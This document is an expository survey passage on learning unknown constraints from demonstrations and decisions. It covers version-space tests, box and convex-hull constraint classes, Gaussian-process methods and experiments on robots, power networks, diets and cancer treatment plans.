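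Rejecting one point can show that others are infeasible too. Suppose an expert rejects (4, 4) in the earlier example. Then (7, 5) must also be infeasible, because (4, 4) lies halfway between it and the accepted decision (1, 3), and would have to be feasible if both of them were. Each rejection therefore rules out a wedge-shaped region that extends away from the accepted decisions. This inference doesn't use the cost, so it holds even if the learner has misunderstood what the decision-makers wanted.

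If a rejected decision lies inside the convex hull of the accepted ones, either a decision is mislabeled or the true feasible region isn't convex. Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi assume this never happens and suggest removing contradictions from the data beforehand. That is sensible for typing errors, but it could also delete the only evidence that the region isn't convex.

The researchers tested the method on treatment plans for breast cancer patients. Clinics have written guidelines for these plans, such as a maximum dose to part of the heart, but oncologists don't follow them strictly, and none of the accepted plans in this data set met all eight. The program used a random 60% of the plans to learn ten linear constraints on 14 measurements, and the researchers tested the constraints on the rest. On average, oncologists had accepted 98% of the test plans that satisfied the learned constraints,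 and 94% of the accepted plans satisfied them.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the data came from only five real patients, four with accepted plans and one with a rejected plan. The researchers made the other 100 plans by randomly changing the doses in the real ones by up to 20%, and gave each new plan the same label as its original, so all the rejected plans came from one patient. They then split the plans at random, which meant variations of the same patient's plan could appear in both the training data and the test data. The test shows that the method can tell accepted from rejected variations of these five plans, but gives little evidence of how it would judge a new patient's plan.

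### Choosing one region out of many

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh describe the smallest and largest consistent regions, but their program returns just one region, the one that minimizes a loss function (a formula that scores each candidate). If the user has a rough idea of the constraints, the loss can measure the distance from that idea. Otherwise, it can favor constraints that are close to the observed decisions or evenly spread around them.

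The choice of loss strongly affects the recovered region. In one test with five decisions and four unknown constraints, a loss with no built-in preference returned the largest consistent region. On the same data, a loss that prioritized evenly spread constraints, then closeness, returned the smallest, which is the convex hull. A planner would be free to use every ambiguous point in the first case and none in the second. When the user's initial guess was a region far larger than the data supported, the program returned it unchanged because it was still consistent with the data.

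A single region can still be useful where mistakes do little harm. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh used 100 daily records of what a person ate, covering 26 foods, to learn 30 constraints on the person's diet. With only the eight nutritional limits they started from, the diet with the most protein included more than nine servings of juice and six of sausage. With the learned constraints, it had moderate amounts of a greater variety of foods, and its average distance from the recorded days fell from 30.5 to 15.2. Nobody tried the diet, so the researchers treated the shorter distance as a sign that it would be more palatable.

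The diet also can't contain more protein than the best recorded day, because the program is built to make that day optimal. This kind of learned region is therefore more useful for finding different meals or pursuing a new goal than for doing better on the old one.

### Learning a power network

The most developed recent work also returns one region. *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions* (Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou, 2025) considers decisions made under changing conditions, such as the output of power plants as prices and demand vary. Each decision is optimal for the conditions at the time, perhaps with some noise. The learner knows the linear cost and infers how the feasible region depends on the conditions.

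Their constraint class starts from a simple shape, such as a box, and lets the learner stretch, rotate, flatten and move it. For example, doubling a square with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and moving it by (1, 1) gives a square with corners at (1, 1) and (3, 3). In symbols, the feasible decisions are

x = A(s)z + b(s), for every z in the starting shape,

where s stands for the conditions. The learner chooses how A and b depend on s. A starting shape with more dimensions can produce regions with more corners.

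Two losses measure how well a learned region fits the observed decisions. The predictability loss is the distance that an observed decision would have to move to become optimal in the learned model. The suboptimality loss combines how far the decision is outside the learned region with how much worse its objective value is than the learned optimum. Both losses are zero only if the decision is exactly optimal.

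Suppose a plant must produce at least some unknown amount, each unit costs 3, and the observed output is 6. If the learned minimum is 5, the predictability loss is 1 and the suboptimality loss is 3, because producing 5 units instead of 6 would save 3. If the learned minimum is 7, the observed output is infeasible by 1 and both losses are 1. The suboptimality loss is therefore larger when the limit is too loose than when it is too strict. If each unit cost 0.5, the suboptimality losses would be 0.5 and 1, so the stricter limit would have the larger loss. Minimizing this loss may therefore favor limits that are too strict or too loose, depending on the unit cost.

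Fitting the region is difficult because A and z are both unknown, so Ren and colleagues improve them in turn, which may find only a local optimum. If the learner is only allowed to resize and move the starting shape, the problem becomes convex and much faster to solve.

The test used a simulated power system with five regions, three plants and five transmission lines. The training data contained 100 examples of demand, prices and plant output, but not how much power each line carried. On 200 new cases, the best version had a prediction error of 1.50, compared with 2.58 for a method that learned a quadratic cost instead of constraints. The convex version took a fraction of a second to train, but its prediction error was at least 3.36.

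In a second experiment, the learner was given the locations of the plants and the capacity of each line, and inferred which regions the lines connected. Its answer fit all the training data perfectly but had four lines, while the real network had five. Because the data contained no noise, the real network must also fit perfectly, so the version space contained at least two networks and the learner returned the wrong one.

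If all four lines exist, an operator who relied on this answer would be too cautious, but would only miss some ways to move power. If one of them doesn't exist, the operator would not be cautious enough and might make a plan that depends on it.

Keeping every network that fits would have been practical here. Ten possible connections give only 1,024 networks, and Ren and colleagues estimated that checking each one takes 2.64 seconds, so checking them all would take about 45 minutes. They gave this estimate to show how slow an older method would be compared with theirs, which found an answer in 23.5 seconds. But the slower search would also have shown which connections appear in every network that fits, which appear in none, and which remain uncertain.

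### The convex hull as a trust region

Operations researchers also use the hull of past decisions to keep an optimizer away from decisions for which a learned model is likely to be inaccurate. In *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues (2021) work with data that record both decisions and their outcomes, such as the toxicity of a chemotherapy regimen. They train a model to predict the outcome and require the prediction to stay within a limit. Optimizers tend to pick extreme decisions, and the model is usually least accurate far from its training data. The researchers therefore allow only decisions inside the hull of the data, which they call a trust region.

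Their program writes the new decision as a weighted average of past decisions, so unlike Lindner and colleagues' method, it doesn't have to compute the hull's faces. Each past decision needs its own weight, so when there are many, the program starts with a few and adds others only if they could improve the answer.

One of their case studies is about planning food aid for Syria with the World Food Programme, a United Nations agency. A simulator produced 121,589 food baskets made from 25 foods and scored each from 0 (inedible) to 1 (perfectly palatable). The planner looks for the cheapest basket that meets nutritional needs and has a predicted score of at least 0.5. The prediction is more likely to be right for a basket inside the hull, but that basket may still be unacceptable because the data include baskets with low scores.

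The hull can also contain areas with no data, such as the space between two separate groups of past decisions. Maragno and colleagues therefore draw a separate hull around each group and require the new decision to be in one of them. Where the model predicts accurately outside the data, they let the planner go beyond the hull by a chosen distance.

Later work still uses the hull, including *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026), which mentions an ellipsoid fitted to the spread of the data as an alternative. If no decision in the hull satisfies the learned constraint, the paper's program allows a violation and adds a penalty to the objective. This guarantees an answer, but for a safety limit it would usually be better for the planner to report that it found no acceptable decision.

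Maragno and colleagues' other safeguard is closer to keeping every constraint that fits. They train several models on different samples of the data, or with different methods, and limit the share that may predict a violation. If the limit is zero, a decision has to satisfy every model. But these models are a small sample of those that would fit the data, and they may all be wrong about the same decision. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) instead uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's errors on held-out data into error bounds that hold with a chosen probability.

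## How can a program check a point against every remaining constraint?

A program can check a point against every remaining constraint by looking for a counterexample. To prove that the point is safe, it searches for a constraint that fits the data but forbids the point. If none exists, every remaining constraint allows the point.

Checking the constraints one by one is usually impossible, because there are infinitely many. Suppose an obstacle on a line is a single interval from a to b, including both ends. Demonstrations show that positions 0 and 10 are safe, and cheaper alternatives show that 3 and 6 are unsafe. The version space is then every pair with

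0 < a ≤ 3 and 6 ≤ b < 10.

A program could check only a random sample of these pairs, but it might miss the ones that make a point unsafe. Position 9.9 is unsafe only if b is at least 9.9, which is true of 2.5% of the pairs. A sample of 100 has about an 8% chance of including none of them, and the program would then wrongly certify 9.9 as safe.

### The infeasibility test

Optimization software is good at questions of the form "is there a θ that meets all these requirements?" The learner wants to know something about every θ, but "every remaining constraint allows this point" means the same as "no remaining constraint forbids it". In their 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues therefore test a point with two searches:

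1. Require the point to be unsafe, and look for a θ that also fits all the data. If there is none, the point is guaranteed safe.
2. Require the point to be safe instead, and look again. If there is none, the point is guaranteed unsafe.

If both searches find a θ, the point is ambiguous.

| Position | A consistent interval that contains it | A consistent interval that avoids it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
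| 4.5 | 3 to 6 | none | guaranteed unsafe |
| −1 | none | 3 to 6 | guaranteed safe |
| 8 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 6 | ambiguous |

No demonstration went near −1, but any interval containing both −1 and 3 would also contain 0, which is known to be safe.

If both searches fail, the version space is empty and one of the learner's assumptions is false. In that case, a program that ran only the first search would certify every point as safe. To avoid this, the program should begin by finding one θ that fits the data.

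That θ, which gives the interval from 3 to 6, also saves work later. It shows that no point outside the interval can be guaranteed unsafe and no point inside it can be guaranteed safe, so the program needs only one more search for each point.

The test works the same way with the KKT conditions. Chou and colleagues add the requirement on the point to those conditions, and the solver searches for θ and the multipliers together.

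### One search per cell on a grid

On a grid, a program can run the test on every cell. In the 2018 method, Chou and colleagues force one cell at a time to be safe and check whether their integer program still has a solution. If it doesn't, the cell is guaranteed unsafe. They can skip the cells that demonstrations visited and test the others in parallel.

On the 5×5 grid with the U-shaped obstacle, eight searches can classify the eight cells the agent never entered, whereas listing the possible unsafe sets would require checking 256 combinations. The difference is much larger on bigger grids, because the number of searches grows with the number of cells, while the number of combinations doubles with each unvisited cell.

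If the learner assumes nothing about the obstacle's shape, these searches are easy. To test a cell, the program can mark every other unvisited cell as unsafe, since no evidence limits how many cells may be unsafe. If some lower-cost alternative still contains no unsafe cell, the cell being tested must be unsafe. So a cell is guaranteed unsafe exactly when some lower-cost alternative passes through it and otherwise stays on visited cells.

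The searches become harder when the learner assumes the obstacle has a particular shape. If it is a box, for example, marking two cells unsafe also makes every cell between them unsafe, so the program has to consider many cells at once.

### From a point to a region

A continuous space has too many points to test individually. Chou and colleagues therefore use volume extraction, which finds the largest box around a point that shares its verdict. For a point p that is guaranteed unsafe, the program solves

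minimize ε, subject to: θ fits the data, p′ is within ε of p in every coordinate, and θ allows p′.

The program chooses θ, the nearby point p′ and ε together. The answer is the distance to the nearest point that at least one remaining constraint allows, so every closer point is guaranteed unsafe. For a guaranteed-safe point, the program looks for the nearest point that at least one remaining constraint forbids.

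Around 4.5, the half-width is 1.5, because the obstacle might run only from 3 to 6, and positions just outside that range would then be safe. Around 4, the half-width is 1, so the program would certify 3 to 5 and need another query for the rest. The boxes also have the same half-width in every direction, so a long, narrow region can take many queries to cover.

Volume extraction is harder than testing a point because p′ is unknown. Suppose the rule is x⁴ + y⁴ ≤ θ. At the point (1, 2), this becomes 17 ≤ θ, which a linear program can handle. If x and y can vary, the program has to handle their fourth powers as well. So in the KKT method, Chou and colleagues use the point test for curved boundaries like this one, and volume extraction only for flat ones.

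### Shortcuts for boxes and convex sets

If the obstacle is a single box with sides parallel to the axes, the guaranteed-unsafe region is also a box, because the overlap of any number of such boxes is a box. The program can start at a guaranteed-unsafe point and find each side with a binary search.

In the interval example, the program might start at 4.5 and search for the upper end of the guaranteed-unsafe region, which must lie below 10 because 10 is safe. It tests the midpoint, 7.25, which is not guaranteed unsafe, then 5.875, which is, and keeps halving the gap. After ten tests, it has located the end at 6 to within about 0.005. A box in six dimensions has 12 sides, so it needs 12 such searches.

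The guaranteed-safe region is more complicated. Suppose only two obstacles fit the data:

- a wide one with x from 0 to 4 and y from 0 to 1;
- a tall one with x from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 4.

The two possible obstacles overlap in a unit square, which is guaranteed unsafe. Together they form an L, and everything outside the L is guaranteed safe. As a shortcut, Chou and colleagues suggest searching outward from the square in each direction until the points become guaranteed safe, drawing a box around the points reached, and certifying everything outside that box as safe. Here the box is 4 by 4 and contains (3, 3), so the shortcut doesn't certify that point, although the point test would because neither obstacle covers it.

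This shortcut is sound because every remaining obstacle contains the starting point, so the lines the program searches span each obstacle's full width and height. The shortcut's formula in the paper's appendix takes the intersection of the possible obstacles, but it should take their union for this argument to hold, as in the paper's illustration.

If the obstacle can be any convex shape, the guaranteed-unsafe region is also convex, so the program can test a few points and certify the whole convex hull of those that are guaranteed unsafe. If the safe set, rather than the obstacle, is a box or convex, the same shortcuts apply with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped.

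### Extracting the whole version space

Testing points doesn't show how much of the version space allows an ambiguous point. For that, the program needs the version space itself. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, extract it one box at a time. These boxes are ranges of values for θ, not obstacles. The program

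1. finds the largest box in which every θ fits the data;
2. records this box and excludes it from further searches;
3. repeats until no consistent θ is left.

For example, suppose that 0, 4 and 10 are safe, and that a cheaper alternative shows that at least one of 3 and 7 is unsafe. The obstacle is still a single interval, and it can't cross 4, so there are two possibilities:

- 0 < a ≤ 3 and 3 ≤ b < 4
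- 4 < a ≤ 7 and 7 ≤ b < 10

On a graph of a against b, these are rectangles with areas of 3 and 9. The program finds the larger one first, then the smaller one. The third search fails, so the program stops.

No position is guaranteed unsafe in this example, even though an obstacle certainly exists. If all the pairs are equally likely, the areas still give probabilities. The obstacle has a 75% chance of being to the right of 4. Position 8 is unsafe for pairs with a total area of 6 out of 12, so it has a 50% chance of being unsafe.

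The program checks the worst corner of a box to make sure that every θ in the box fits the data. Suppose one requirement is 2θ₁ − 3θ₂ ≤ 10, and the box is centered at (4, 1) with half-widths of 0.5 and 1. The left side is 5 at the center. At the worst corner, it increases by 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4 to reach 9, so the requirement holds throughout the box. This calculation lets the solver choose the center and the half-widths together, without checking each θ separately.

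The KKT conditions also involve multipliers, which could differ for each θ. For obstacles made of boxes, one set of multipliers is enough, because a side's position can vary only if its multiplier is zero.

The program measures the size of a box by the geometric mean of its half-widths, which ranks boxes in the same order as volume but is easier for solvers to handle. A side whose position is fixed has a half-width of zero, so the program must leave it out, or every box would have a size of zero.

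### Why the extraction covers everything, and when it ends

Chou and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. The covering theorem is that if the program stops, its boxes contain the whole version space. This holds because the program stops only when it can find no consistent θ outside the boxes it has recorded.

By the termination theorem, the program always stops if the obstacle is a union of a known number of boxes. In that case, the version space is also a union of finitely many boxes. Once the solver has settled all the either/or choices, such as which side of the obstacle a point is on, the data fix the position of each side of the obstacle, limit it to a range or leave it free. Each combination of choices therefore gives one box, and there are finitely many combinations.

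The sides of all these boxes, when extended, divide the space of θ into a grid with cells of different sizes. The largest box always ends on grid lines, because otherwise it could grow to the next line. Each round therefore removes at least one whole cell, so the program eventually runs out of cells.

For other constraint classes, the program may never stop. If the version space is a triangle, for example, no finite number of boxes with sides parallel to the axes can fill it exactly. Chou and colleagues suggest replacing the boxes with zonotopes, shapes made by adding line segments together. Zonotopes can have slanted sides, so they often fit better, but finding large ones is a harder optimization problem.

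Stopping the extraction early is dangerous because a learner that is missing some constraints may certify unsafe points as safe. In the example with two rectangles, a program that stopped after the first round would conclude that the obstacle is to the right of 4 and certify position 3 as safe, although it might not be.

### How long the searches take

Chou and colleagues reported the KKT method's average times over ten queries. Testing a point took 0.073 seconds for the robot arm near the glassware, 16.4 seconds for the bartender and 26.6 seconds for the quadrotor. Volume extraction took 12.1 seconds for the bartender and 43 seconds for the quadrotor. Testing 1,000 points one after another for the quadrotor would take more than seven hours.

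The number of unknowns does not reliably predict how long it takes to extract the whole version space. Chou and colleagues needed about one second for a maze with 30 unknowns, but 30 minutes for a curved constraint with four, where they had to use zonotopes.

Computation time also depends on the kind of evidence. In the maze, updating the version space with 30,000 points from a laser scanner took 1.4 seconds, because the scanner shows whether each point is safe. When a robot arm bumped into something, its sensors showed only that some part of its surface had made contact. The researchers represented this surface by 300 points, at least one of which had to be unsafe. Processing this single bump took 30 minutes, because the solver had to consider which of the points might be unsafe.

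Choices like these make integer programs hard. Deciding whether a set of linear inequalities with 0-or-1 variables has a solution is NP-complete, so a fast method for all such problems could also quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. In the worst case, adding one variable can double a solver's search.

The number of variables grows in proportion to the number of trajectories. For the robot arm in the 2019 paper, Chou and colleagues sampled 250,000 unsafe trajectories for each stretch of a demonstration but gave the solver only 500. Discarding the rest is safe, but the learner may certify less as a result.

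Solvers usually avoid trying every combination. They first let the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which makes the problem much easier to solve. If this version has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable, tries 0 and 1 separately, and repeats. It may find a consistent θ on the first branch, but it has to rule out every branch to prove that none exists. Guaranteed verdicts therefore tend to take longer than ambiguous ones.

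Chou and colleagues suggest running searches in parallel by dividing the possible values of θ into separate boxes, extracting the version space in each, and combining the results.

### When "infeasible" is not a proof

If a solver runs out of time without finding a consistent θ, the program should treat the point as ambiguous, because a longer search might have found a constraint that forbids it.

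Volume extraction can still give a useful answer if the solver times out, because solvers normally report both the best solution so far and a limit that no solution can beat. If the nearest counterexample found so far is at a distance of 1.5, and the solver has proved that none is closer than 1.1, the program can certify a half-width of 1.1. Using 1.5 would be a mistake, because the solver may not have found the closest counterexample.

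Rounding is a subtler problem. In the interval example, 0 is safe, so a must be greater than 0. Solvers generally can't handle strict inequalities, so a programmer might write a ≥ 0.001. If the program then tests position 0.0005, it will find no consistent interval containing that point and will label it guaranteed safe, even though the true obstacle might start at 0.0003. Writing a ≥ 0 avoids this error because it keeps every possible value of a. The only drawback is that the program can no longer certify 0, which is already known to be safe.

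The guarantee breaks if M, the large number in the either/or conditions, is too small, but M can also be too large. Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if M is larger than any possible gap between a data point and a side of the obstacle. In the first interval example, if a and b must be between −20 and 20, no data point can be more than 30 from either end, so M = 31 is large enough.

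A huge M causes a different problem, because solvers accept a 0-or-1 variable that is slightly off, such as 0.99999 instead of 1. If M is 1,000,000, this error loosens the condition by 10 units. The solver might then accept an interval that doesn't contain 3 or 6, and the program would wrongly call 4.5 ambiguous. This mistake reduces coverage but doesn't create a false guarantee. The program can detect it by checking the interval against the original data.

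A solver's report that no solution exists can't be checked so simply, because a rounding error may have made the solver discard a branch that contained one. Chou and colleagues note that satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which search for solutions to combinations of logical and arithmetic conditions, can replace integer programming when the inequalities are linear. Many of these solvers calculate with exact fractions, which avoids rounding errors but can be slower.

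## How does the approach scale to many dimensions and unknown shapes?

A learner that assumes nothing about the constraint's shape can't handle many dimensions. If it divides each dimension into 10 ranges, a flat map has 100 cells, but the six-dimensional space of poses for a robot's hand has a million. Chou and colleagues' 2018 grid method needs a 0-or-1 variable for every cell.

A faster computer wouldn't help much, because on a grid the learner can guarantee that a cell is safe only if a demonstration visited it. A hundred demonstrations with 50 points each can visit at most 5,000 of the million cells, or 0.5%.

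### How a box extrapolates

A box in six dimensions takes only 12 numbers to describe, and each further dimension adds two. Knowing that the safe set is a box also allows conclusions about points far from any demonstration.

Suppose a robot carries a full cup, and the unknown rule limits its speed and the cup's tilt. In one demonstration it moves at 0.2 meters per second with the cup tilted by 10 degrees. In another it moves at 1 meter per second with the cup upright. Any box that contains both points also contains every combination of speeds from 0.2 to 1 meter per second and tilts from 0 to 10 degrees, so two points are enough to show that a rectangle is safe. In six dimensions, two points that differ in every coordinate do the same for a six-dimensional box.

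The learner can certify even more from a single unsafe point. Suppose it infers that a tilt of 15 degrees at 0.5 meters per second is unsafe. That speed is within the certified range, so the tilt must break the rule, and tilts of 15 degrees or more are unsafe at every speed. With six numbers, one such point rules out everything beyond it in one direction, whatever the other five numbers are.

All of this fails if the limits depend on each other. If the cup spills only when the robot is both fast and tilted, the safe set isn't a box, and the learner will certify 1 meter per second at 10 degrees as safe even though the cup spills there. Neither demonstration contradicts this. The learner makes this mistake because it assumes the limits are independent, which is also what lets it handle six dimensions.

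### An arm, a quadrotor and a block

In their 2019 paper on high-dimensional constraints, Chou and colleagues tested box-shaped constraints on three simulated robots. The first was an arm with seven joints that brought a cup to a person. The arm's hand had to stay within a box of positions. Two of the hand's three rotation angles could vary by only 1.5 degrees either way, and the third was free. The learner was given the shape of the safe set, a six-dimensional box, but not the positions of its sides.

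A computer generated seven demonstrations that minimized joint movement. Everything the learner certified from them was correct, and its regions matched the true ones almost exactly.

The researchers then recorded five demonstrations by a person in virtual reality. These weren't optimal, so the learner used only alternatives whose cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's. It could also ignore some alternatives if no box fit them all. At first it wrongly inferred a limit on the free angle. In the fifth demonstration, this angle came close to both ends of its range, which removed most of the error.

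The second robot was a quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state. The unknown constraint applied to only three of those dimensions, the rotation speeds, and two demonstrations around a known obstacle were enough to recover the limits exactly. This shows that the method can handle complicated dynamics, but it tested only a three-dimensional constraint. The later KKT method recovered 23 unknown parameters for a quadrotor, though these described several simple limits rather than one complicated shape.

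In the third test, an arm pushed a block around a table, and the block's center had to avoid an unknown rectangle. The learner had a simulator but no equations of motion. It had to simulate whole alternative paths because the block moves only when the arm pushes it, so the learner couldn't change a short stretch of a demonstration and then rejoin the original path. Whole alternatives contain many points that might be the unsafe one. Two demonstrations were still enough because the learner knew that the forbidden area was a single rectangle. Its regions matched the true ones well, and it made no errors in what it certified.

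### How a neural network compared

In each test, Chou and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same safe and unsafe trajectories, from ten random starts. The network was less accurate than their method on all three robots, and its accuracy sometimes fell with more demonstrations. A network returns one constraint that roughly fits the data, and new data can change that constraint arbitrarily. On the quadrotor, the network also had fewer unsafe trajectories to learn from, and in the block test it couldn't properly represent that only one point on an unsafe trajectory has to be unsafe.

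The comparison's setup favored the box method, which was given the true shape of the constraint while the network was not. The network was also scored only at points that the box method had certified, so the results don't show how it would do at the points the box method leaves ambiguous.

The network did better with the human demonstrations of the arm than with the computer's. Chou and colleagues attribute this to a larger number of unsafe trajectories, but their appendix lists fewer training trajectories for the human demonstrations (49,900) than for the computer's (70,000), so the reason is unclear.

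### Adding boxes until the data fit

For obstacles of unknown shape, Chou and colleagues start with one box and add another whenever no choice of θ fits the data. With only two boxes for a U-shaped obstacle, the learner certified some safe ground as unsafe. Adding a third box removed this error but also lowered coverage, a drop that can't happen when the constraint class stays fixed.

The grid method made no mistakes on the U, but it certified much less. The network got some of the corners wrong.

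The researchers chose the six demonstrations of the U to be informative. When they used 35 random start-goal pairs instead, the learner certified more of the safe set but less of the obstacle, because many trips never came near the obstacle. The learner's accuracy hardly changed.

Another test used a slanted shape like a tilted letter I, which no finite number of upright boxes can describe exactly. Fitting the data from one, two, three and four demonstrations required 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes, respectively. The neural network was about as accurate as the boxes in this test. It doesn't have to approximate slanted edges with upright boxes, and it had plenty of unsafe trajectories to learn from on a flat map with simple dynamics.

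The computing times suggest that extra boxes can be more expensive than extra dimensions.

| Test | Unknown set | Demonstrations | Sampling alternatives | Finding a θ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shape | 2 dimensions, 3 boxes | 6 | 15 seconds each | 40 seconds |
| Tilted I | 2 dimensions, up to 6 boxes | 4 | 10 seconds each | 15 to 20 seconds |
| Arm, computer demonstrations | 6 dimensions, 1 box | 7 | 12.5 minutes in total | 2 seconds |
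| Quadrotor | 3 dimensions, 1 box | 2 | 8.5 minutes in total | 12 seconds |
| Block | 2 dimensions, 1 box | 2 | 2 hours each | 1 second |

The six-dimensional box took 2 seconds, while the two-dimensional U took 40 seconds. Each box adds more either/or choices for the solver, and in the worst case the search grows exponentially with the number of boxes.

### Too many boxes or too few

If the learner allows more boxes than the obstacle needs, the guarantee still holds because the spare boxes can be empty, but the learner can lose almost all of its guaranteed-safe region. Suppose the obstacle takes three boxes and the learner allows four. The fourth box can be tiny and cover any point that no demonstration has visited, and the four boxes will still fit all the data. No unvisited point is then guaranteed safe, just as on a grid.

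A minimum size for the boxes helps, because a spare box then fits only where the demonstrations leave a large enough gap. In the test with the tilted I, every box had to be at least 1.25 units wide and high. But this doesn't help much in high dimensions. If the minimum width is a tenth of the space's width in each dimension, a six-dimensional space has room for a million boxes that don't overlap, and ruling out a spare box would require a demonstrated point in every one. The arm avoided this problem because its safe set, rather than its obstacle, was a single box.

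Using the fewest boxes that fit the data avoids spare boxes, but the learner can no longer guarantee that the regions it certifies as unsafe really are. Suppose there are two small pillars, at (0, 0) and (4, 4), and the demonstrations show that both points are unsafe. One box is enough to fit this data, but it has to contain the whole square between the pillars, so the learner certifies all of that square as unsafe, including the free ground at (2, 2). Chou and colleagues use a similar example in their proof.

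Too few boxes can also make the learner certify unsafe ground as safe. Suppose a robot has only worked in the front half of a warehouse, where one box explains all its detours. A learner limited to one box will mark the back half as safe even if there is a rack there, because nothing in the recordings contradicts it. The recordings can therefore prove that the learner needs more boxes, but they can't prove that it has enough.

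As demonstrations cover more of the space, the smallest number that fits should approach the true one. This is reassuring for a small room, but covering the space becomes impractical in many dimensions.

Chou and colleagues also state that when the learner uses the smallest number of boxes, each box at least touches the true obstacle. They argue that if a box lay entirely outside the obstacle, it could be removed and the remaining boxes would still fit the demonstrations. This is right if each unsafe trajectory has only one undecided point, but it doesn't hold in general. Suppose a trajectory has two undecided points, one of which is really safe. A box around the safe point satisfies the program, and without that box nothing would explain why the trajectory is unsafe.

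### Convex hulls in many dimensions

A learner that uses convex hulls doesn't have to choose a number of boxes, but it may need a huge number of demonstrations. In Lindner and colleagues' setting, each policy is a point with one coordinate per feature, and a task with a linear reward always has a best safe policy at a corner of the true safe set. The hull includes a corner only if one of the demonstrated policies is at that corner.

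With n limits and d features, the number of corners can grow in proportion to n^⌊d/2⌋. For 20 limits, the maximum is 20 corners with two features, 170 with four and 4,004 with ten.

Lindner and colleagues' convergence theorem converts the number of corners into a number of demonstrations. Let v be an upper bound on the number of corners. If the demonstrators are optimal and their rewards come from the same distribution as future rewards, then

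k ≥ log(δ/v) / log(1 − δ/v)

demonstrations are enough to keep the chance that the hull lacks a best policy for a new task below δ. Suppose every feature has a minimum and a maximum, so that the safe set is a box, and δ is 5%. With two features, the box has 4 corners and the formula gives 349 demonstrations. With ten, it has 1,024 corners and the formula gives about 203,000. This is a worst-case bound, and a learner may need far fewer if most tasks lead to the same few corners.

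Filling the whole safe set is harder still. György Elekes proved in 1986 that the convex hull of N points in a d-dimensional ball fills at most N/2ᵈ of the ball's volume, however the points are arranged.

To prove this, suppose the ball has radius 1 and its center at 0. For each of the N points x, there is a smaller ball whose diameter is the segment from 0 to x. These smaller balls cover the hull. If a point y of the hull were outside all of them, then y·y would be greater than y·x for every x. But y is a weighted average of the x's, so averaging these inequalities with the same weights would make y·y greater than itself, which is impossible. Each smaller ball has a radius of at most 1/2, and so at most 1/2ᵈ of the original ball's volume. The hull therefore fills at most N/2ᵈ of the original ball.

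With 10 features, a learner needs at least 512 demonstrators to fill half of a ball, and with 20 it needs at least 524,288. A planner can still do well with a hull that fills very little of the safe set, if the hull contains good policies for the tasks that come up.

The hull also gets harder to compute, since the hull of 20 points in ten dimensions can have up to 4,004 faces. Lindner and colleagues suggest approximating the hull when the dimension is very high or there are many demonstrations.

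### Gaussian processes keep a probability

Grids, boxes and hulls let a learner keep a set of constraints. More flexible models can represent irregular shapes, but they replace this set with a probability or a single constraint.

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) presents a method for learning obstacles such as trees, which would take too many boxes to represent. The method uses the KKT conditions without choosing a shape first. At every point of a demonstration, it checks whether the known constraints alone can explain why the demonstrator didn't do better. If they can't, the unknown constraint must be active there, so the point is on its boundary.

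The program then calculates the direction of the constraint's push, which is at right angles to the boundary. In the earlier example, the robot stopped at (1, 1) even though moving straight down would have lowered its cost, so the program would record that the boundary passes through (1, 1) and is horizontal there. It discards points where more than one direction fits.

The conclusions up to this stage are proven, provided the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal, but the next stage is statistical. The researchers fit a Gaussian process to the boundary points and directions, which gives every other point an estimate and an uncertainty. They assume that the true constraint is a random draw from this model, rather than a member of a chosen class.

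The table compares the Gaussian process with a neural network and with the 2020 KKT method using boxes. For each method, it lists the percentage of points wrongly classified as safe, then the percentage wrongly classified as unsafe. In the column with a margin, the Gaussian process classifies a point as safe only if the point's predicted probability of being safe is at least about 99%.

| Unknown constraint | Gaussian process | Gaussian process with margin | Boxes | Neural network |
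|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall of a cup | <0.1 / <0.1 | 0 / 4.7 | 22.6 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 0 |
| Height limit for a car on hills | 1.7 / 0.4 | <0.1 / 66.3 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0 |
| Two boxes, quadrotor | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.1 / 87.2 | 0 / 0 | 10.9 / 0 |
| Tree, quadrotor | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0 / 37.8 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0 |
| Obstacle for a three-joint arm | 1.4 / 0.7 | <0.1 / 73.5 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

The boxes fit the obstacle perfectly when it was two boxes and the program was told so. The Gaussian process was much better at the irregular shapes. The boxes' large errors don't contradict the guarantee for keeping every constraint, because in those tests the assumed class of shapes was wrong and the program returned a single fit. The researchers stopped the program after two hours with six boxes for the tree, and after six hours with ten boxes for the arm.

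The margin nearly eliminates points wrongly called safe, but on the hills, the model with a margin wrongly marks about two thirds of the map as unsafe, mostly far from the demonstrations. Without a margin, many of the model's errors are inside obstacles, where no demonstration can provide data. These errors are less dangerous than errors at the edge, since a robot can't reach the middle of an obstacle without crossing its boundary.

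Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the model needs boundary points spread densely over the space and may struggle with high-dimensional constraints. None of their five constraints had more than three dimensions, although the quadrotor's state had 12.

### Choosing the demonstrations

If boundary points are scarce, the learner can request demonstrations likely to supply them. The method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, from December 2025, draws several plausible constraints from the Gaussian process. For each one, it finds the boundary point where the model's uncertainty is highest and picks a start and a goal so that the shortest safe path should touch the boundary there. Because the obstacle could bulge outward or curve inward at that point, the method tries one start-goal pair for each case.

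In a quadcopter example with an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the model classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were random. With three obstacles on a flat map, it classified between 99.6% and 100% correctly, compared with between 94.9% and 99.1% for random starts and goals. Most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles.

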